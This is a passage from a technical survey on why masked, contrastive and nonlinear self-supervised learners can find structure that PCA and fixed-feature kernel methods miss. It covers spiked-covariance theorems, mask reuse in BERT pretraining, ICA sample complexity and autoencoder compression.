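Expanding the square gives a constant, a term that rewards useful weights, and a penalty of fourth order in the weights. The reward is

$$2\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big[\chi_i(1-\chi_j)\big]\,w_iw_j\Sigma_{ij}=2\rho(1-\rho)\,a\;u^\top(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,u .$$

A coordinate cannot be hidden and visible at once, so $\chi_i(1-\chi_i)=0$ and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ drops out. Learning a direction therefore reduces the masked-prediction error only through correlations between different coordinates, whereas in plain reconstruction all of the direction's variance counts.

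Suppose there are three coordinates. The first two share a common signal, and the third is independent noise with a large variance:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&2&0\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Direction $u$ | Total variance $u^\top\Sigma u$ | Off-diagonal part |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | 5 | 0 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 3 | 1 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | $-1$ |

PCA with $k=1$ keeps the third coordinate and loses the shared signal. The masked reward is largest for the shared direction.

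For $\rho=1/2$, the full masked loss is smallest when $w_3=0$ and $w_1w_2=1/2$. The product $1/2$ is the ordinary regression coefficient for predicting either of the first two coordinates from the other. The minimum loss is 4.25, compared with 4.5 for a network that always outputs zero. The loss does not determine $w_1$ and $w_2$ separately, but a slight penalty on the size of the weights makes them equal, which gives the shared direction.

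This advantage depends on which coordinates the mask hides. In the example with two classes in the plane, where the linear autoencoder learned the useless vertical coordinate, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated. A linear model therefore cannot predict one from the other, and masking favours neither. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, the new coordinates would be correlated, but masking would then favour the original vertical direction, as the linear autoencoder did. Masking helps when the useful signal is spread over many coordinates and the nuisance variation is confined to single ones.

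### A spike that PCA cannot find

Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that this difference persists with finite data in high dimensions. In their model, the coordinates of a sample are

$$x_i=\sqrt{\frac\beta d}\,\lambda\,v_i+\sqrt{\gamma_i}\,z_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,d .$$

The vector $v$ is the spike, $\lambda$ is its strength in a given sample, and $z_i$ is standard normal noise. The noise variances $\gamma_i$ differ between coordinates but are the same for all samples. They come from a distribution that has mean 1, a finite second moment, and no values below some positive constant. In the theorem, $\lambda$ and the coordinates of $v$ are also standard normal.

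For any fixed $\beta>0$ and masking ratio $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a finite ratio $n/d$ above which masked linear reconstruction achieves weak recovery. That is, with probability tending to 1, every global minimiser of the loss has an alignment with $v$ above a fixed positive constant. The loss is averaged exactly over all masks.

The second half of the theorem gives conditions under which PCA fails. If the noise variances have no upper limit, the alignment of PCA tends to zero at every fixed $n/d$. If they have an upper limit $\gamma_+$, the same holds provided that

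$$\beta\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac1{\gamma_+-\gamma}\right]<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\gamma^2}{(\gamma_+-\gamma)^2}\right]=\infty .$$

Under the first condition, the spike is too weak to create an eigenvalue above those of the noise, even in the population covariance. The second condition concerns the shape of the noise distribution near its upper limit.

One noise distribution in the paper has variances between 0.25 and 2.5, with small values more common than large ones. The first condition then becomes $\beta<1.125$. Under this noise, PCA does not find a spike with $\beta=1$ at any fixed ratio $n/d$, because its leading direction consists of noisy coordinates. If the noise had the same average strength but were the same in every coordinate, PCA would find the spike once $n$ exceeded $d$.

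Uneven noise is essential to the result. When every coordinate has the same noise variance, the replica method predicts the same threshold for masked reconstruction as for PCA. The theorem also does not show that masking beats every classical method. Statisticians have long known that deleting the diagonal of the covariance matrix before computing its eigenvectors removes much of the effect of uneven noise. In simulations, masked reconstruction aligned better with the spike than both this method and HeteroPCA, a more refined correction. The difference may come from the penalty term, which reduces the network's reliance on noisy coordinates.

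### Reusing masks

The theorem assumes an average over all masks, which training approximates by drawing a fresh mask each time it uses a sample. A cheaper procedure draws $q$ masks per sample at the start and reuses them. For a weak spike, Medina Moreira and colleagues use the replica method to predict a recovery threshold of

$$\frac nd\approx\frac{\mathbb E[\gamma^2]}{\beta^2}\left[1+\frac1q\left(\frac1{2\rho(1-\rho)}-1\right)\right].$$

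The factor in square brackets is the number of samples needed relative to training with fresh masks:

| Masking ratio $\rho$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Reusing a single mask increases the error most at extreme masking ratios, because each view then has few hidden or few visible coordinates. The first few extra masks give most of the improvement. The law is the same for linear, tanh and ELU units, and holds in a similar form for ReLU.

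Even with fresh masks, training needs more samples than a method that knows the noise variances. Such a method could recover the spike once $n/d$ exceeded $1/(\beta^2\,\mathbb E[\gamma^{-2}])$. For the distribution of noise variances between 0.25 and 2.5, training with fresh masks needs about 3.4 times as many samples when the spike is weak.

Medina Moreira and colleagues then tested the effect on deep networks by training BERT-Medium, a small transformer that predicts hidden words, with one mask per text, ten masks, or fresh masks. Its average scores over eight language tasks were 62.7, 65.8 and 66.4 respectively, and the order was the same in seven of the eight. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 72.9, 76.3 and 76.8. All scores are averages over three pretraining runs. Most of the gain came from going from one mask to ten, as in the table. Earlier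 work on the language model RoBERTa had found that fresh masks helped only a little, but its comparison already used ten masks per text.

Fixed and fresh masks are harder to compare on images, because standard training also crops and flips the images at random, so even a fixed mask hides different content each time. Without cropping and flipping, fresh masks gave better probe accuracy than a single fixed mask, both for a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At suitable masking ratios, fresh masks alone did about as well as the full standard procedure, which hid 62.5% of each CIFAR-10 image and 75% of each ImageNet-100 image. Adding cropping and flipping substantially narrowed the gap on ImageNet-100, mainly by improving the results with fixed masks. The transformer comparison used one training run per setting,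 so small differences in it mean little.

In autoencoders trained on the same images without masks, reconstruction error kept falling as training continued, while linear-probe accuracy sometimes got worse.

### Predicting one coordinate at a time

Masked prediction is also possible without a bottleneck. Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression*, hide one coordinate at a time and predict it from all the others with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. This produces $d$ separate predictors. They prove a formula for the average squared error on new data as $n$ and $d$ grow together. When $n>d$ and the penalty tends to zero, it becomes

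$$\frac{n}{n-d}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}} .$$

The second factor is the error with unlimited data, and the first is how many times larger a finite sample makes it. At $n=2d$ the error is twice its unlimited-data value, and as $n$ approaches $d$ it grows without bound, as it did for the denoising autoencoder.

For a single spike in isotropic noise, Wortsman and colleagues prove that PCA has a lower reconstruction error than the masked autoencoder at any signal strength, given unlimited data. When the spike is spread over many coordinates, each pair is only weakly correlated, so the visible coordinates predict the hidden one poorly. The matrix of all $d$ predictors still contains information about the spike, and its largest eigenvalue separates from the rest exactly when $n/d>1/\beta^2$, the same threshold as for PCA.

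Masked regression does better on sequences. In an autoregressive process, each value equals the previous one times a constant, plus noise. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, masked regression has a lower error than PCA unless PCA keeps at least 19.5% of the $d$ directions. Masked regression is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it cannot use the coordinate it predicts, but it also has the advantage of $d$ full predictors, whereas PCA must compress the data to $k$ numbers. The comparison therefore does not show which method would give a better $k$-number representation.

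BERT originally hid 15% of the words, while masked autoencoders for images often hide 75% of the patches. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (Dong, Wang and Kluger, 2025) studies how much of the input to hide, using a regression for a single hidden target. A higher masking ratio $\rho$ hides the target more often, so the number of training examples for it rises to $\rho n$, but it also removes more of the inputs that could predict the target.

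If the inputs are uncorrelated and the target has no noise, the test error for $d/n>\rho$, relative to always predicting zero, tends to

$$1-\frac{\rho n}d+\frac{\rho^2}{(1-\rho)(d/n-\rho)} .$$

For $d=2n$, the best masking ratio is about 26%, and the error is still 92% of the error from predicting zero. Masking helps much more when a strong spike correlates the inputs. In that case, two parts of the bias can nearly cancel at an intermediate ratio. The best ratio is higher for targets that align closely with the spike, so no single ratio suits every feature. Dong and colleagues therefore draw a new ratio at random for each masked example. They report better results than with a fixed ratio for models of images, text, DNA and gene activity in single cells.

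Their regression treats each target separately, so it omits the competition between directions for a place in the bottleneck, which is central to Medina Moreira and colleagues' result. Its curves agree with those of real networks, which suggests but does not establish that the same mechanism produces both.

### The same gain without reconstruction

*The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2021) had already found a similar advantage over PCA for a linear contrastive encoder. Its augmentation randomly splits an input's coordinates into two halves and uses them as a positive pair. Each half has zeros where the other has data. The probability that the first half contains coordinate $i$ and the second contains coordinate $j$ is $1/4$ when $i \neq j$ and zero when $i=j$. Rewarding similarity between the halves therefore uses only the off-diagonal part of the covariance,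 as masked prediction does. On the three-coordinate example, the encoder learns the shared direction.

Their general model has $k$ signal directions and uneven noise. The signal must spread over many coordinates, and the noise variances must be of similar size but have a sufficient gap between the $k$-th and the next. If $U$ is the true signal subspace and $\hat U$ the learned one, the distance $\lVert\sin\Theta(\hat U,U)\rVert_F$ ranges from 0 to $\sqrt k$. When the noise is strong enough relative to the signal, the expected distance for the linear autoencoder is at least a constant times $\sqrt k$, however much data there is. For the contrastive encoder it is at most a constant times

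$$\frac{k^{3/2}\log d}{d}+\sqrt{\frac{dk}n} .$$

With $d=1{,}000$, $k=5$, a million samples and a constant of 1, this is about 0.15, compared with a maximum distance of 2.24. The first term reflects the signal lost along with the diagonal, and the second is sampling error.

The result extends to downstream tasks whose labels depend linearly on the hidden signal. As $d$ and $n/d$ grow, the best linear probe on the contrastive encoder approaches the performance of a probe on the true signal directions, while a constant gap remains for the autoencoder. Few other results in this area give an upper bound for one method and a lower bound for another on the same task.

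Ji and colleagues present this as an advantage of contrastive over generative learning. The later theorem on masked reconstruction suggests otherwise, because an autoencoder has a similar advantage there without any negatives. In the contrastive model, the negatives contribute products of different samples, which average to zero when the data have mean zero, so the gain comes from comparing disjoint parts of the same input.

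Masking the input is not enough if the autoencoder reconstructs the same coordinates it receives. Ji and colleagues consider this case, with half of the coordinates masked, and the autoencoder then performs PCA on a matrix whose diagonal entries are counted twice. In the three-coordinate example, the noisy coordinate scores 10 and the shared direction 5, instead of 5 and 3, so PCA favours the noisy coordinate by a wider margin. Their lower bound for the autoencoder still holds.

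### The objective and the network

Every masked or contrastive encoder in this section with a proven advantage over PCA is linear, as is PCA itself. A linear encoder is a kernel encoder with $\phi(x)=x$, so these encoders have no depth, attention or feature learning, and their advantage comes from the objective.

A fair comparison of a masked transformer with a kernel encoder would therefore train both on the same masked objective and the same augmented data. Likewise, a proof that the network matters has to use data on which changing the objective does not already explain the gain. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) studies a different kind of data, whose hidden structure does not appear in the covariance.

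## Where learned features beat fixed ones

A proof that learned features beat fixed ones needs a model of the data, a guarantee that training leads the network to a good solution, and a lower bound for the fixed-feature method. The guarantee must cover training because training may never find the good weights, even if they exist. The lower bound is needed because a kernel method that provably works with a million samples may also work with a thousand. Both methods should also use the same training objective.

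### Rivals of different strength

PCA is the easiest baseline to beat. Even the linear masked autoencoder of Medina Moreira and colleagues beats it, so beating PCA is weak evidence that hidden layers help.

A random-feature model, which trains only the output layer on top of $M$ random hidden units, is harder to beat. As $M$ grows, it approaches a kernel method, so its failure at small $M$ may only mean that it has too few features. A given kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel or a particular neural tangent kernel, is not limited by a number of features, but another kernel may succeed where it fails. The strongest baseline is the set of all feature maps with a feasible number of features, including those designed for the expected kind of problem.

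For this last comparison, the lower bound has to cover a family of problems, for example one for each direction $v$, and require the same feature map to be used for all of them. If it covered only one problem, and the answer depended on a single known direction $v$, the single feature $v^\top x$ may solve it.

### What theorists have proved with labels

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and the label is $y=|v^\top x|$ for an unknown unit vector $v$. Ben Arous and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a single neuron of the same form finds $v$, up to its sign, from about $d\log d$ samples.

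Some kernels, including the Gaussian kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network, do not change when both inputs are rotated together. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $d^{\ell+1}$ samples, these kernels learn at most the part of the label that a degree-$\ell$ polynomial can express. A quadratic polynomial captures 87.6% of the variance of $|v^\top x|$, so the kernels leave at least 12% unexplained until $n_L$ approaches $d^4$, and at least 5% until it approaches $d^6$. No sample size that is a fixed power of $d$ brings the error to zero. For $d=100$, $d\log d$ is about 460 and $d^4$ is 100 million.

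Like all the earlier separations, this result assumes one particular input distribution. At the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Feldman and colleagues asked, as an open problem, whether learned features can still beat fixed ones when the network must succeed under every input distribution. Barzilai proved that they can in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (October 2026).

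Barzilai considers inputs made of $b$ blocks of $b^2$ bits, so the input dimension is $d=b^3$. Each block has a hidden rule such as "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off", and the label is $+1$ if the input satisfies at least one of the rules. For any fixed target error below $1/4$, a two-layer ReLU network learns every such labelling in time $\exp(O(b^{2/3}\log^2 b))$. If linear rules on a fixed feature map can express all the labellings, the map has at least $2^{cb}$ features, for some constant $c>0$.

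Training takes one step on the hidden layer and then fits only the output layer. During that step, random noise in the biases leaves a few hidden units active on just a handful of positive examples. The step turns each of these units into a counter, whose output on a new input depends on how many of the input's bit values never occurred in those examples. The output layer combines the counters to approximate the rules. Useful units are rare, so the network has to be extremely wide, and the training time grows faster than any power of $d$. If the network is given time $R$, fixed features need a dimension of at least $R^{\Omega((\log R)^{1/3})}$. If the constant in the exponent is 1, $R = 10^{12}$ gives about $10^{36}$ features.

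One version of the COLT problem, for a fully connected ReLU network trained by SGD, remains open. *VALG* (2026), which presents an AI system for research in machine-learning theory, states the question as whether the number of fixed features needed is always at most a constant times the number of training steps times the number of weights. Barzilai's network connects each hidden unit to only one block, and its first step uses injected noise and only the signs of the gradient. Barzilai lists ordinary SGD without injected noise as the natural next question.

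Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, limit the advantage that learned features can have. If SGD with rounded gradients learns a class of functions under every input distribution, then, with 99% probability, a combination of random features approximates a target drawn at random from the class. The number of features is polynomial in the numbers of training steps and weights and in the inverse of the rounding precision. This is compatible with Barzilai's result, which requires one feature map to express every function in the class exactly, because Karchmer and Malach allow small errors and a few exceptions. Their theorem suggests that learned features need a favourable input distribution to have a large advantage on typical targets.

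Pretraining relies on one anyway, since unlabelled data can only help if the distribution of the inputs says something about the task.

### Structure that the covariance does not show

Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, study inputs that look like pure noise to PCA. In their spiked cumulant model, an input is standard normal in every direction perpendicular to the spike $v$. Along the spike,

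$$v^\top x=\frac{\sqrt\beta\,g+\xi}{\sqrt{1+\beta}},$$

where $g$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $\xi$ is standard normal. The division gives this projection a variance of 1. The covariance of the data is therefore the identity, and PCA has nothing to find. But the projection isn't normal. For $\beta=10$ it has two narrow bumps at about $\pm0.95$, and its fourth moment is 1.35 instead of 3. All moments up to the third agree with those of Gaussian noise.

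Cumulants of order three and above measure correlations among three or more coordinates, and they are all zero for a Gaussian distribution. In an experiment cited by Székely and colleagues, removing these cumulants from each class of the CIFAR-10 training images lowered the test accuracy of deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

Székely and colleagues prove that no method can reliably tell such data from Gaussian noise when the number of samples $n$ grows more slowly than $d$, in the sense of $n=d^\theta$ with $\theta<1$. Their formula for the likelihood ratio suggests that slightly more samples than this are enough in principle. In small simulations, a search through all $2^d$ candidate spikes started to succeed at around $n=d$, but for $d=100$ it would have to check about $10^{30}$ candidates. The known methods that run in a reasonable time need about $d^2$ samples.

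They then trained two-layer ReLU networks with $M=5d$ hidden units to classify single inputs as spiked or Gaussian, with $\beta=10$. A classifier given $v$ would be right about 71% of the time. With a number of samples proportional to $d^2$, the networks learned the task and some hidden units aligned with the spike. Random-feature models of the same width stayed at chance.

In a control experiment with the spike in the covariance instead, the networks needed a number of samples proportional to $d$, and random features needed a number proportional to $d^2$. Random features do work in this setting, so a general failure of the method does not explain the gap in the main experiment. Still, $5d$ random features are far fewer than the roughly $d^2/2$ products of two coordinates, so they approximate the corresponding kernel poorly.

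In another experiment, Székely and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture on generated image-like inputs with sharp edges and $d=20$. They rescaled the output so that training moved the hidden layer less in each successive network. The more a network behaved like a fixed-feature model, the more data it needed, and the one closest to fixed features failed even with 20,000 samples.

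These experiments use labels for which distribution each input came from, so they are only a proxy for unsupervised learning. The labels need no manual annotation, because anyone with whitened data can generate Gaussian noise to compare it with. But Székely and colleagues did not freeze the networks and probe them on another task. The evidence for both the success and the failure is also numerical.

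### How firm the $d^2$ threshold is

The figure of $d^2$ rests partly on a conjecture that has since turned out to be false. The low-degree method asks how well a polynomial $g$ of the whole data set, of degree at most $D$, can separate the spiked distribution $P$ from the noise distribution $Q$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}=\max_{\deg g\le D}\frac{\mathbb E_P[g]-\mathbb E_Q[g]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q[g]}} .$$

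Székely and colleagues prove that for $D$ slightly above $\log n$, this advantage vanishes if $n=d^\theta$ with $\theta<2$ and diverges if $\theta>2$. To conclude that no efficient method works below $d^2$, they need the low-degree conjecture, which Hopkins formulated in 2018. Roughly, the conjecture is that if the advantage stays bounded and the problem is sufficiently symmetric, no polynomial-time test succeeds on a slightly noisier version of the problem.

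Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, refuted the original wording by exploiting the way it added noise, and proposed a simple repair. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then used polynomial error-correcting codes to refute a broader version that predicts longer running times from higher degrees. Their main counterexample takes somewhat more than polynomial time to solve, but they also found one for rectangular tables of data that takes only polynomial time. That case is close to the one here, because $n$ samples with $d$ coordinates form such a table.

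*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) also refutes the standard polynomial-time version. It constructs random graphs on $N$ vertices in which every set of up to about $(\log N)^2$ edges is distributed exactly like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage in recognising the graphs. A test based on the rank of a matrix still recognises them in time proportional to $N^2$, even after a small fixed fraction of the edges has changed at random. The construction extends to Gaussian data.

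The theorem about polynomials still holds, since it does not depend on the conjecture. Lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use only noisy averages over the data, also give $d^2$. The counterexamples have an algebraic structure that the spiked cumulant model lacks, and Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure. But algebra can also help in models close to this one. If there is no noise along the spike, so that $v^\top x$ is exactly $\pm1$, methods based on integer lattices can find the direction in regimes where low-degree polynomials fail, though even slight noise makes these methods fail. On noisy data, $d^2$ is the best that known efficient methods achieve, and nobody has proved that efficient methods cannot do better.

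### Finding the spike without labels

Independent component analysis (ICA) solves the same problem from unlabelled data. It whitens the inputs and looks for the unit vector $w$ that makes $w^\top x$ least Gaussian, as measured by the average of a contrast function $G(w^\top x)$. On patches of photographs, ICA finds small edge detectors much like those in the first layer of a deep convolutional network, whereas PCA finds wave patterns that cover the whole patch.

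Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, ask how many samples ICA needs in the spiked cumulant model. Let $\alpha=w^\top v$ be the overlap with the spike. A random start has $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt d$. The lowest power of $\alpha$ in the expected loss is the fourth, so the average push towards the spike is of order $\alpha^3$, while the squared length of a single-sample gradient is of order $d$. With a suitable step size, and ignoring constants, the overlap after $t$ samples follows

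$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\frac{\alpha^5}{d}.$$

If $\alpha$ starts at $1/\sqrt d$, it takes about $d^3/4$ samples to rise noticeably above zero. This agrees with the rigorous result for SGD on fresh samples, which gives $d^3$ samples up to logarithmic factors.

Averaging the loss over many directions around $w$ reduces the number to about $d^2$. The equation then becomes $d\alpha/dt\approx\alpha/d^2$, so the overlap grows exponentially from the start. Ricci and colleagues prove this for contrast functions whose expansion also starts at the fourth order, such as the excess kurtosis $G(s)=s^4-3$. Commonly used contrast functions have a second-order part that adds noise but no signal, and for them the number stays near $d^3$.

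FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, does worse. From a random start, a single step recovers the spike with on the order of $d^4$ samples, and provably makes no real progress with fewer than $d^3$. For $d=100$, requirements of order $d^2$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ correspond to roughly 10,000, a million and 100 million samples. FastICA needs fewer samples on real images. On ImageNet photographs, it failed to find a non-Gaussian direction with $2d$ patches but found one with $2d^2$. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to how far photographs are from Gaussian.

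The ICA encoder $f(x)=w^\top x$ is linear, so these results don't show that a hidden layer helps. Its advantage over PCA comes from the loss, as in masked linear reconstruction. The paper also has no lower bound for other kernels.

### What a polynomial kernel can do

A polynomial kernel also has access to fourth-order structure before any training, because its features include products of coordinates. Whether learned features still have an advantage depends on how the kernel method uses that information.

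With labels and a least-squares fit, the kernel needs far more data than the network. Every polynomial of degree three or less has the same average over spiked and Gaussian inputs, so fitting one to the labels does not help. By the rule of Ghorbani and colleagues, a rotation-invariant kernel needs around $d^4$ samples to fit anything beyond degree three, compared with $d^2$ for the networks in the simulations. However, Székely and colleagues note that the proofs of such rules assume isotropic Gaussian inputs, so applying this one here is an extrapolation.

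Without labels, the kernel does much better. Let $\kappa$ be the excess kurtosis along the spike, which is $-1.65$ for $\beta=10$. Take the kernel $(x^\top x')^4$, average it over all pairs of samples, and subtract the terms that Gaussian data would produce. Each pair then contributes an expected signal of $\kappa^2$ and noise of order $d^2$. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the ratio of total signal to total noise is of order

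$$\frac{n\,\kappa^2}{d^2}.$$

A fixed kernel therefore detects the spike once $n$ is well above $d^2$, where the networks also succeed. This fits a remark by Székely and colleagues that above $d^2$ a polynomial of fourth order in each sample can solve the problem.

Finding the direction is harder than detecting that there is one, but sometimes a kernel can do that as well. Consider kernel PCA with the kernel $(x^\top x')^2$, whose features are products of two coordinates. For a symmetric matrix $A$ with squared entries summing to 1, the feature $x^\top Ax$ has variance

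$$2+\kappa\,(v^\top Av)^2 .$$

If $\kappa$ is positive, $A=vv^\top$ has the largest variance, and kernel PCA should find the spike. There are about $d^2/2$ such features. If we treat them as independent, which is only a heuristic, the PCA threshold from the spiked covariance model gives $n\approx2d^2/\kappa^2$. For a Laplace distribution, $\kappa=3$ and this is about $0.22\,d^2$. For the two-bump distribution, $\kappa$ is negative, so the spike has the smallest variance and kernel PCA discards it.

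The large gap in the simulations comes from a labelled task with one way of fitting the features, so it does not show that networks need fewer unlabelled samples than every polynomial kernel method.

### A hidden spike next to a visible one

A more promising model has two spikes, one of which helps find the other. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues give each input a random strength $\lambda$ along a direction $u$ and a random strength $\nu$ along a perpendicular direction $v$. They rescale the data along $v$ so that its variance there is 1, as in pure noise. The two strengths are uncorrelated but dependent. In one example, $\lambda$ is standard normal, and $\nu$ equals $-\sqrt2$ if $|\lambda|<0.674$ and $+\sqrt2$ otherwise. PCA can find $u$ from the covariance, which is $I+\mathbb E[\lambda^2]\,uu^\top$,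 but the covariance contains no information about $v$.

The network is an autoencoder with one hidden unit, whose encoder and decoder share the weights $w$:

$$\hat x=w\,\sigma(w^\top x),\qquad \lVert w\rVert=1 .$$

Let $m_u$ and $m_v$ be the overlaps of $w$ with the two spikes. Early in training, to leading order,

$$\frac{dm_u}{dt}\approx a\,m_u,\qquad \frac{dm_v}{dt}\approx c\,m_u^2 ,$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the activation $\sigma$ and the data, and $c$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[\lambda^2\nu]$. In the example this average is about 1.21. If $a>0$, the overlap with $u$ grows exponentially from $1/\sqrt d$ and becomes noticeable after a time of order $\log d$. If $c\ne0$ as well, the growing overlap with $u$ pushes $w$ towards $v$ at the same time. ICA has no such push in the spiked cumulant model, where it has to start on a nearly flat part of the loss.

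In this example, ReLU, ELU and sigmoid units can recover both spikes, while a tanh unit finds only $u$ because tanh is odd and so produces no third-order term in the loss. If the lowest-order dependence is instead through $\mathbb E[\lambda^3\nu]$, tanh succeeds and ReLU fails, because ReLU has no fourth-order term. A purely quadratic unit finds neither spike quickly.

Conde Mendes and colleagues prove the success for gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the population loss (unlimited data), assuming weights of fixed length and a smooth activation. For $n$ proportional to $d$, they compute the minimum training loss with the replica method, and simulations at $d=2{,}000$ match this value in the examples they show. They also predict that SGD needs about $d\log d$ samples, but they get this estimate by heuristically converting training time into samples. The proof that PCA fails also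 covers finite samples.

The better representation has the higher reconstruction error. Whatever the activation, the output is a multiple of $w$, and the multiple closest to $x$ is the projection $w\,w^\top x$, which a linear autoencoder returns. A researcher who chose between a linear and a nonlinear autoencoder by reconstruction error on new data would therefore always choose the linear one. When the labels were the sign of $v^\top x$, the linear autoencoder's representation predicted them no better than chance, while those of the successful nonlinear units did clearly better. However, all the nonlinear units examined needed more samples than PCA to find $u$.

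The comparison here is only with PCA, but the model may allow a stronger result. A simple procedure can replace the network. It finds $u$ with PCA, then averages the inputs with weights that depend on $(u^\top x)^2$. The weighted average points towards $v$, and order $d$ samples should be enough. The weights use a direction learned from the data, so this is not a kernel method. A kernel with linear and quadratic features would have to pick out $(u^\top x)^2$ from about $d^2/2$ other features, and by the rough count above it would need order $d^2$ samples. Proving that the kernel needs this many would give a separation on unlabelled data against a much stronger baseline than PCA, but Conde Mendes and colleagues do not attempt this.

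### Contrastive learning with ReLU units

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, follow the training of a whole hidden layer. Their inputs combine a sparse signal with dense noise:

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^s z_j a_j+\xi .$$

The $s$ directions $a_j$ are perpendicular and of length 1, and each is spread over many coordinates. The coefficients $z_j$ are $-1$, 0 or 1, and all but a few are zero. The input dimension $d$ is a large power of $s$, so the noise vector $\xi$ is far longer than the signal. The downstream label is either a weighted sum of all the $z_j$ or the sign of a single $z_j$.

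The augmentation randomly splits the coordinates into two halves, as Ji and colleagues later did for linear encoders. The noise in the two halves is independent, but a sparse feature usually affects both. Wen and Li prove that SGD on a version of InfoNCE then aligns the hidden units with the sparse features. Each unit responds strongly to only a few features, and every feature has some units of its own. A linear probe on this representation reaches a vanishing error with slightly more than $s$ labels.

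Without augmentation, the same network attains a small contrastive loss but learns the noise. Its representation of an input is almost the same as its representation of that input's noise alone, so the probe fails no matter how many labels it is trained on. Both results are theorems, and together they prove a separation between the objectives with and without masking.

The comparison with a linear method is less complete. Wen and Li's units output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold, which removes small amounts of noise. A linear predictor cannot do this. If $s=10{,}000$ and all the label weights and model constants are 1, then summing the projections $a_j^\top x$, even with every $a_j$ known, gives a signal of variance $\log\log s\approx2.2$ and noise of variance $\sqrt{\log s}\approx3.0$. The signal-to-noise ratio falls as $s$ grows. But the noise in any single projection has a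 standard deviation of about 0.017, while an active feature contributes 1, so a threshold separates them easily.

This argument covers only linear predictors on the raw input. The main theorems give no lower bound for kernels, whose features can also include thresholds. Thresholded features in random directions would respond mostly to the noise, since a random direction has little overlap with any $a_j$, but this is only an intuition. The training procedure is also partly artificial. Wen and Li raise the thresholds on a hand-set schedule and draw polynomially many fresh samples at each step, without working out the exponent.

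In the table, "proved" means proved within the setting of each theorem. Only the first row has a proof that learned features beat a method stronger than PCA, and that proof uses labels.

| Work | What training optimises | Rival | Success | Failure of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barzilai | Classification loss on labels | Every feature map of feasible size | Proved | Proved |
| Székely and colleagues | Classification of spiked against Gaussian inputs | $5d$ random features | Simulated | Simulated |
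| Ricci and colleagues | Non-Gaussianity of one projection | No kernel beyond PCA | Proved, with about $d^2$ samples | Proved for PCA, which sees only the covariance |
| Conde Mendes and colleagues | Reconstruction with one nonlinear unit | PCA | Proved for unlimited data; replica method and simulations for $n$ proportional to $d$ | Proved |
| Wen and Li | InfoNCE with complementary masks | Linear predictor on the raw input | Proved | Argued without a theorem |

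## Whether depth helps

Esser and colleagues asked whether deeper networks provably beat kernel methods. Their question combines the claim that a trained network beats a kernel with the claim that a deep trained network beats a shallower trained one. Only the second is about depth, because a network with a single trained hidden layer can beat a kernel, as Barzilai's does for labelled data.

The distinction between expressivity and learnability also matters. An expressivity result shows that some setting of a deep network's weights solves the problem, whereas a learnability result shows that training finds such weights from a feasible number of samples.

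### Deeper decoders for sparse data

Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, study an encoder that compresses $d$ numbers to $k$ bits, followed by a linear decoder:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(Bx),\qquad \hat x=A\,f(x).$$

Each coordinate of the input is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise normal with variance $1/p$, so its overall variance is 1. A good compressor should exploit the zeros. The paper proves that gradient descent ignores them. As $d$ grows with $k/d$ fixed below 1, the squared error per coordinate tends to

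$$1-\frac2\pi\cdot\frac kd ,$$

whatever $p$ is. For $k=d/2$ this is 0.682, compared with 1 for always predicting zero, and it is the same for data with no zeros at all. This is a theorem about gradient training, although it assumes unlimited data, solves for the best $A$ exactly at every step and adds a little noise to the updates of $B$.

Training misses the zeros because $B$ starts random and ends close to a random rotation. Each bit then records the sign of a sum over many coordinates. The typical size of such a sum hardly depends on which coordinates are zero, so the pattern of zeros averages out.

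An encoder could instead store the signs of $k$ individual coordinates. This is worse for sparse normal data but better if the nonzero values are $\pm1/\sqrt p$ and $p$ exceeds $2/\pi\approx0.64$. In a simulation on such data with $p=0.8$ and $k=d$, the error quickly fell to about 0.363, stayed there for a while, and then dropped to 0.2 as the encoder switched to single coordinates.

Adding a nonlinear function $\psi$ after the decoder helps with sparse normal data. If $B$ is a random rotation and $A=B^\top$, the error per coordinate tends to

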